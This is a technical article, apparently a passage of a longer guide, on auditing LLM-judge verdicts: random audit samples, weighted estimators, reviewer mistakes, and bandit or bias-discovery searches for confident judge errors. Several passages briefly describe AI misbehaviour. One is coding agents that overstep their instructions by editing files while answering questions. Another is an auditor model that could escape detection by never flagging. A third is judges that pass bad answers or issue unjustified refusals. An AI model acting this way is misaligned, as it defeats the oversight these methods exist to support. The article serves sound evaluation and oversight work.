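The last row is close to the best split for estimation alone. It assigns most of the budget to stable items because they are so numerous that uncertainty about their error rate accounts for most of the total uncertainty. But it leaves most of the flipped errors uncorrected. Even a plain random sample of 120 gives a slightly better error count than the paired design, though it finds only a third as many errors. The argument for pairing is that it fixes almost all the errors the queue can catch and still produces a tolerable estimate.

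A team can also review some kinds of stable items at a higher rate than others. Zhu's judge wrongly accepted absent points far more often than it wrongly rejected present ones, so a team with a similar judge might review stable passes at three times the rate of stable fails. It should still review some fails, because the pattern may not hold for its own items.

### A protocol with random review

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very similar arrangement for training language models. A solver model answers a question, and an auditor model flags answers it thinks are wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a more expensive reviewer, such as a human or a structured debate between models. Each unflagged answer also goes to the reviewer with a fixed probability ρ. The random draw takes place after the answer and the auditor's decision are final,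 and neither model can see the result.

Random review matters because the auditor is also learning. If reviewers checked only flagged answers, an auditor that never flagged anything would never be caught missing an error. With random review, every wrong answer reaches reviewers with probability at least ρ, and a miss exposed this way can count against both models.

To estimate how well the system performs, Agarwal and colleagues use the same weighting as above, with π = 1 for flagged answers and π = ρ for the rest:

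estimate = (1/n) Σ S_i g_i/π_i,

where S_i is 1 if answer i went to the reviewer and 0 if it didn't, and g_i is the value of the outcome, for instance a high value for a correct answer and a low one for a missed error. They warn that a small ρ gives high variance, and that the result is unbiased only with respect to the reviewer's verdicts, which may differ from the truth. They also say that nobody should record an unreviewed answer as verified. For an LLM judge, this means that a stable pass outside the audit sample should not become a reference label just because nobody objected to it.

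Replacing the auditor's flag with a flip gives the paired design. The arithmetic is the same, since it doesn't depend on why an item was flagged. One disadvantage of flips is that an item with a fixed verdict will never flip, whereas an auditor can learn to flag a confident mistake once random review has exposed it. The paper proposes the protocol but doesn't test it in its main experiments, which use programming problems where a test suite can check the code directly.

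### Relatives in law and statistics

Lawyers faced the same problem before LLM judges existed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software marks the documents that are likely to be relevant, people read those, and the rest go into a discard pile. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample from the discard pile to estimate what share of it is relevant. The stable items in LLM evaluation correspond to the discard pile.

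The legal version also shows why the rate alone can mislead. Suppose the search found 5,000 relevant documents and the elusion rate is 1%. If the discard pile holds a million documents, 10,000 relevant ones are still in it, so the search found only a third of the total. Likewise, a 5% error rate among stable verdicts can mean many errors if there are many stable verdicts.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample to correct an estimate based on many machine judgments. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the estimator for a judge that has graded N items, n of which also have human labels:

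μ = (average verdict over all N items) + (average of human label minus verdict over the n labeled items).

Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers label a random 100 of the 1,000 and overturn six passes and one fail. The correction is (1 - 6)/100, or minus five points, so the estimated share of good answers drops from 80% to 75%.

The variance of this estimate is

σ²(verdict)/N + σ²(label - verdict)/n.

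In the example, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the 100 human labels alone. Without the judge, a team would need about 225 human labels to get the same standard error. The error is lower with the judge because the second term is small when the judge usually agrees with people.

This method helps estimate how many answers are good, but not how often the judge is wrong. The reviewers disagreed with seven of 100 verdicts, so the estimated error rate is 7%, with the same margin of error as without the method. A team that wants to know its judge's error rate still needs the sample sizes given earlier.

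The saving also shrinks when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Suppose a strong model fails 10% of its tasks and the judge is wrong about 10% of them. A human label then has a variance of 0.09, and the difference between label and verdict has a variance between 0.09 and 0.10, so the correction saves nothing. Weighting the judge's verdicts more carefully can help, but Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

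Stanford AIMS Lab also describes active evaluation, in which people label the items where the judge is least confident. This assumes that the judge and the human agree on easy items, so labeling those would change nothing. The assumption fails for consistently wrong items, where the judge is confident but the correction is large. A team that labeled only low-confidence items would have something like a flip queue, and would correct its estimate without labels for the consistently wrong items.

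Active statistical inference, a 2024 method by Zrnic and Candès, selects items at random, with higher probabilities for uncertain ones, and weights each label by the inverse of its item's selection probability. It can also mix in uniform sampling to keep any item's probability from getting too close to zero. For example, suppose one rule reviews every flipped item and no stable ones, while another reviews a random 12% of all items. Mixing the two equally gives flipped items a 56% chance of review and stable items a 6% chance. The chance for stable items is almost the same as in the running example.

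### Reviewing confident verdicts last

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) measured what a team gains by reviewing confident approvals last. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about "all" and "some". One MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The formula in the answer key has this backwards and means that every relaxing vacation includes both. Two reviewers checked 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items and found that about 42% of the formulas in each group were wrong.

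The researchers then tested whether a judge could have directed the reviewers to those errors. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, answered "yes", "no" or "?" to whether a formula was correct, and proposed a replacement when it didn't answer "yes". Reviewers would start with items whose replies a program couldn't parse, then check the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. The study simulated this review with an annotator who corrects every error they see.

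| Formulas and review order | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas with Gemma's corrections, "yes" last | 20% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of items the annotator had to review before 90% of the formulas were correct. The order of review explains only part of the difference, because the third method accepts Gemma's proposed replacements before any human looks at them and so starts from a much better collection than the first.

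The order still makes sense for this judge. About half of the items got a "yes", and more than 97% of those were correct. A reviewer who started with those items would read more than 30 correct formulas for every incorrect one.

Results for other judges are less reassuring. Across three judges and three collections, the final formula was correct for an average of 93% of "yes" verdicts, 51% of "no" verdicts and 28% of "?" verdicts. But the third collection was a control in which every formula was already correct, so a "yes" there could not be a mistake. Without it, the figure for "yes" would be about 90%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the annotator had to review 46% of FOLIO to reach the 90% target, even with the best prompt.

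Reviewing confident verdicts last often means never reviewing them, because a team stops when it runs out of time or reaches its target. The remaining errors are then mostly ones the judge approved, and the team can't tell a judge that is right about 97% of its approvals from one that is right about 90%. A few dozen random "yes" items would be too few to distinguish those two judges, but they would expose a much worse one. Brunello and colleagues advise checking a small calibration set before using the method with a new model or new data. They want to test the assumption that the judge rarely rejects correct formulas. How often it does so determines how much time reviewers waste. A calibration set that includes random approvals would also show how many wrong formulas the judge lets through.

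The judge in this study gave one verdict per item, so "confident" means that it answered "yes" instead of "?", not that it repeated the same answer. But a flip queue uses the same policy and has the same weakness.

### When the reviewer is wrong

So far the reviewers have made no mistakes. Suppose instead that they misjudge 2% of items, in either direction. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard formula for what they will report:

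reported rate = (share of errors caught) × p + (share of correct verdicts wrongly rejected) × (1 - p).

If the true error rate is 5% and reviewers misread 2% of verdicts, the audit's expected error rate is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 6.8%. The team would estimate 64 stable errors instead of 47, and more than a quarter of the verdicts its audit marked as errors would be correct. If the judge had made no errors, the team would still estimate an error rate of 2%.

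The same mistakes hardly matter in the flip queue, where they turn a true rate of 40% into a measured 40.4%. They distort the measured rate more among stable items because nearly all of those are right, so reviewers have many more chances to reject a correct verdict than to miss a wrong one. The audit therefore needs more careful reviewers than the queue does.

A mistake rate of 2% may be optimistic for difficult material. Brunello and colleagues had two reviewers with training in logic judge whether formulas were correct, and the two initially disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items. If one of them was wrong each time, their average mistake rate was at least 4.5% on FOLIO and 3.5% on MALLS.

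If a team knows its reviewers' mistake rates, it can reverse the formula to recover the true error rate. With 2% mistakes in both directions, that rate is (0.068 - 0.02)/0.96, or 5%. But a small sample is rarely enough to estimate the mistake rates precisely, and it is usually easier to have a second person check every apparent error, which is about four items in a sample of 60. If the second reviewer works independently and the team counts only errors that both confirm, the reported rate falls from 6.8% to 4.8%.

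Reviewers who know that the judge passed an answer ten times out of ten may also be inclined to pass it. If this made them miss four in ten errors, and they made no other mistakes, a true error rate of 5% would look like 3%. Reviewers should therefore not see the judge's verdict. Shuffling the flipped and stable items into one list also helps, because reviewers who know that an item came from the flip queue may suspect that something is wrong with it.

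*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives a small example of a blind check. Three LLM judges each looked for one way that coding agents overstep their instructions. For each judge, a person reviewed four transcripts it had flagged, three it had cleared and three borderline ones, without seeing its verdicts or which model was being tested. The person could answer "can't tell". Lim and Neo then weighted the results by each group's share of all the transcripts.

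Two of the judges agreed with the person on every case the person could decide. The third agreed on seven of ten, and after weighting, only 55% of its positive verdicts appeared to be right. On a second look, the person was wrong in all three disagreements. The rubric counted any file edit made while answering a question, but the person had ignored edits to comments and documentation. Without the second look, the team might have discarded a judge that was following its instructions.

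The check provides much less information about what the judges missed, because each judge had only three clearly negative transcripts in the sample. Even if three random items contain no missed behavior, the error rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Rechecking disagreements also wouldn't find errors on which the person and the judge agreed, so someone has to recheck a few of the agreements as well.

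On contested items, a team may want several opinions per item, which leaves fewer items in the audit. Li and colleagues cite work by Dorner and Hardt which found that labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones if the budget is large enough, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons. But having few labels per item causes a problem when a team compares several judges, because a wrong label counts against all the judges that were right. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced 100 human labels per item with five. On one set of sentence pairs, their measure of the variety in the judges' departures from human opinion fell from 4.24 to 3.35, although the judges' answers hadn't changed.

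*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit done by other language models. It covered school test questions that a model had written and an LLM judge had graded, with a pass rate of 97.8% in the main run. Three LLM judges from other companies rescored a sample of 390 questions without seeing the first verdict. They agreed only weakly with the original judge on which questions should pass (kappa about 0.13), and no better with one another. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, but a team still couldn't use these verdicts to estimate how many of the passes were wrong. The rescoring did confirm that fill-in-the-blank questions were worse than multiple-choice ones, so model reviewers can help decide where to sample more heavily.

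## Can reviewers find these items faster than by random search?

A random audit sample lets a team estimate how many errors it has missed, but it finds few of them. If 5% of stable verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who picks verdicts at random checks an average of 20 to find each error. If 0.5% are wrong, the average is 200. A team with an answer key and many judges can rank items by misfit, but most of a judge's everyday work has no key, so the team needs another way to choose which items to review.

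### Paying people to find confident errors

Researchers met the same problem with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and usually give each prediction a confidence score. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls a low-confidence error a "known unknown" and a high-confidence error an "unknown unknown". Confidence here means the classifier's own score, not agreement across repeated judgments.

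Their example is a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. Then one page in 20,000 is a hateful page that the classifier lets through. Someone reviewing random pages would find about 1,000 harmless pages flagged as hate speech for each hateful page the classifier missed.

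The researchers instead paid people online to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for a page the classifier got wrong. Other people checked the answers. The first version worked poorly because workers could wait hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, since those were easy to find. The final version asked for each kind of error separately and paid more for errors the classifier had made with higher confidence.

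With this version, the hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across confidence scores. For an adult content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

The errors the workers found also had something in common. A new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well, which would be unlikely if they were isolated oddities. The model did badly on the errors from the sample, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error.

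A team could similarly pay people to write bad answers that its judge passes. This would reveal weaknesses in the judge, but the team would still have to search its existing items to correct the verdicts it already has.

### Searching by groups

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents such a search. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color is enough to tell these dogs from these cats, so the classifier may label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A reviewer who finds one white dog labeled as a cat should look at other white animals next.

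Their program first groups items that have similar features and confidence scores. It then repeatedly chooses a group and draws a random item from it, and a person provides the correct label. The program must balance returning to groups that have produced errors with exploring groups it has hardly tried. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because a gambler faces the same choice between machines with unknown payouts.

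After trying every group once, the program chooses the group with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of reviews in that group and N is the number in all groups. The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item, minus a charge for the reviewer's effort. The second term is a bonus for groups with few reviews. Here is a hypothetical search after 22 reviews, ignoring the charge for effort.

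| Group | Reviews | Errors | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 1.51 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The program tries group C next, because two correct items are too few to rule it out. If the third item is also correct, C's score drops to 1.45 and the program returns to A, which now scores 1.52.

Each review also leaves fewer unreviewed items in a group, so Lakkaraju and colleagues give older results less weight as that number falls. A result from when a group had 16 unreviewed items counts half as much once eight remain.

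The researchers tested the method on film reviews, sentences labeled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. For each data set, they took the items that the classifier had put in one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and used the search to select up to 20% of them for review. The errors were concentrated in certain groups. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread across groups, was 32 to 37% lower than when the researchers shuffled items between groups.

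Lakkaraju and colleagues scored each search by its regret, the reward it lost compared with always choosing the best group. Their rule had the lowest regret on three of the four data sets, but an existing bandit rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the whole method also beat random selection and a search that began with the least confident predictions.

These tests favored the method because in three of the four data sets the researchers had created the blind spots by removing certain kinds of example from the training data. The researchers state two assumptions: errors must be concentrated in parts of the data, and the available features must be able to identify those parts. If the features can't, no method will do better than random search.

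The choice of features would matter just as much for a judge. Grouping replies by topic would scatter unjustified refusals, like the one about the second floor, across many groups, whereas grouping replies by whether they decline to answer would put those refusals together. People may be better than a program at noticing such a feature. Vandenhof and Law (2019) combined paid workers with a bandit search in *Contradict the Machine*.

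### Errors beyond those expected by chance

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that some confident errors are bound to occur. If a classifier's scores are accurate, 35% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.65 are wrong. Finding those errors shows only that the classifier works as described. They would credit a search only with errors beyond the expected number, which they measure with the standardized discovery ratio:

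ratio = errors found / Σ(1 - c_i),

where c_i is the classifier's confidence on reviewed item i. If a reviewer checks 100 items that all have a confidence of 0.9, we expect ten errors. If the reviewer finds 15, the ratio is 1.5.

Maurer and Bennette's own search uses completed reviews to predict which items are wrong, and gives more credit for errors made with higher confidence. On pictures of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit search. On two collections of sentences, where the classifiers were overconfident mainly at scores just above 0.65, the methods performed about equally well.

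A search can have a ratio above 1 without being better than a random one, though. If a classifier has an average confidence of 0.9 but is right only 80% of the time, even a random search will have a ratio of about 2. A fair test therefore compares the search with a random one.

*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison with 50 reviews from sets of 250 items. Its method looks for predictions that an unusually small change to the input would reverse. On speech sounds, this method found about twice as many errors as expected, while the bandit search and random search each found about as many as expected. On sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident and its errors had no pattern for a guided search to find, the method found about as many errors as expected and the other two found fewer.

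The ratio is undefined for stable verdicts if we treat ten matching verdicts as a confidence of 1, because the expected number of errors is then zero. A team can instead calculate the expected number from the error rate in its random audit sample. Suppose that rate is 5%, and a reviewer follows up one error by checking 40 similar items and finds eight more errors. At 5% we would expect two, so the ratio is 4. This adaptation for judges doesn't come from Maurer and Bennette.

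### How errors cluster in a judge's verdicts

In Zhu's checklist study, the judge's errors were concentrated enough that reviewers who knew where to look could find them faster than by random search. The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, all on 34 of the 130 checklist lines. The five worst lines had 25 of the errors. Each line applied to at most 14 answers, so at least about 36% of the verdicts on those five lines were wrong. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the errors.

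A reviewer doesn't know in advance which lines have the most errors, but finding one error is a good clue that its line has more. We can calculate from Zhu's counts that an error picked at random from the 85 shares its line with at least two others on average. To find them, the reviewer would have to check at most 13 other verdicts.

Reviewers can also find errors faster by looking among the passes, because nearly all the errors were false passes. Zhu's error rates imply about 84 errors among 1,075 passes and one among 725 fails. The table shows how these figures affect how much reviewing is needed.

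| Verdicts to review | Reviews per error |
|---|---|
| Any, at random | 21 |
| Passes only, at random | 13 |
| Others on the same line as a known error | About 7 or fewer |
| Passes on the same line as a known error | About 5 |

These reductions in reviewing effort are probably larger than most teams would see. In Zhu's data, answers to the same question repeat sentences word for word, so similar items are easy to identify. Zhu also ran the judge only once per answer, so some of the errors might not have recurred on a second run.

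Errors also cluster in more natural material. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) examined four LLM judges that decided whether documents were relevant to search queries. They converted each query-document pair into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped pairs with similar vectors. The judges' disagreements with human labels were concentrated in certain groups, often where the query asked for a definition, concerned policy or was ambiguous.

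Pairs that resembled few others caused less systematic disagreement than those in dense groups, so reviewing only unusual items would have been a poor way to find it. But some of the disagreements may not be the judges' errors, since people can also disagree about whether a document answers an ambiguous query.

### Guided search for judges' weaknesses

*RewardExplainer* (2026) traces errors in reward models to their causes. It starts from 50 pairs of answers and keeps those on which the reward model disagrees with a human preference. For each pair, a language model suggests what might have caused the wrong score. The researchers then edit the answers in both directions and keep the suggestion only if the scores change as it predicts. A team could do the same with an error from its audit. If the judge seems to have passed a reply because it sounds cautious, someone can rewrite the reply to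 sound less cautious and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the team can review other cautious replies next.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated a wider search, using pairs of answers in which the better answer is already known. It works in rounds:

1. A language model called the teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a bias on a list, such as a preference for longer answers.
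2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. When it picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a second data set, JudgeBench, to appeal to each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

The search started from seven known biases and found 14 to 48 more in each of seven small judges. One of the biases it found was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The judges always chose the most likely token, so repeating their judgments would have exposed few of these errors.

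Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 19 in the largest, and they take this as a sign that stronger models are more stable judges. But the rewritten answers raised the largest model's error rate by 10.1 points and the smallest one's by only 4.5, partly because the smallest was already close to guessing. Some of the biases may also be spurious, because any increase in errors was enough to count as one.

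The evidence that similarity to past errors speeds up a search comes mostly from question answering. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from Wikipedia paragraphs and, after each round, chose new paragraphs similar to those that had caused errors. Across eight models, 38% of the answers to these questions were wrong, compared with 30% for an earlier method that searched by topic. None of these studies measured how many reviews a guided search would save when checking a judge's everyday verdicts.

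### Planted items

A team can also give the judge items with known answers, so nobody has to review the verdicts. It might take 50 good replies, add a factual error to each and count how many the judge passes. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of research agents this way. It edits verified records of an agent's work to introduce particular kinds of failure, then checks which kinds the judges miss.

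Planting errors gives a miss rate for each kind of error, not an overall error rate. If a judge misses 20% of planted factual errors and 5% of real replies contain such errors, the judge will give wrong verdicts on about 1% of replies because of them. The team has to get the 5% from real data. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

A more serious limitation is that people can plant only the errors they think of. Zhu replaced many of the missing checklist points with similar but different statements, to make the judge's task harder. In the answer about refrigerators, the judge correctly rejected one of these statements, which had heat flowing the wrong way. But it accepted the point about the expansion valve, which Zhu had left out without a replacement.

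*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem in a working system that handles transactions through conversation. In one batch of 100 rounds, the automatic check reported no failures. Across several batches, people who read everything found 30 recurring kinds of problem, of which the check had caught only a small minority. The defects often appeared in the judge's written comments, but its rubric had no category for them. A set of planted errors based on that rubric would probably have had the same gaps. Reviewers can look for problems that nobody anticipated by reading the comments on stable passes, which takes little work.

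### Why guided search can't measure the error rate

Suppose the team in the running example reviews 60 random stable items and finds three errors. It then reviews 40 items similar to one of those errors and finds eight more. If it pooled all 100 reviews, it would get an error rate of 11% and estimate that 103 of the 940 stable verdicts were wrong. The random sample alone gives the correct estimate of 47. The team chose the other 40 items because they were likely to be wrong, so the error rate among them doesn't apply to the rest.

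An automatic scorer's positive verdicts can be right much less often on hard cases than in a representative audit. In one condition of *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 67% were right on 81 hard cases, compared with 23 of 24 (96%) in a representative audit.

Inverse-probability weighting can correct for uneven sampling. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 audit labels, taking extra items from the categories most likely to contain mistakes. They found two wrong labels (2.2%), both in a category of 149 tasks, of which they had checked 25. The weighted estimate is therefore 149 × 2/25, or about 12 wrong labels in 1,400 (0.85%).

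A bandit search usually offers no such correction, because it always picks the highest-scoring group, leaving the others no chance of review at that step. Adding some random draws with known probabilities solves this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that adapts its audits as labels come in but still selects items randomly. The method's estimates remained valid even when every judge failed on the same 8% of items.

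Keeping the two sets of reviews separate is simpler. The team estimates 47 stable errors from the 60 random items, subtracts the 11 it has now corrected, and expects about 36 to remain. If the 40 similar items had all been correct, the estimate of 47 would not change, because the other errors could be of a different kind.
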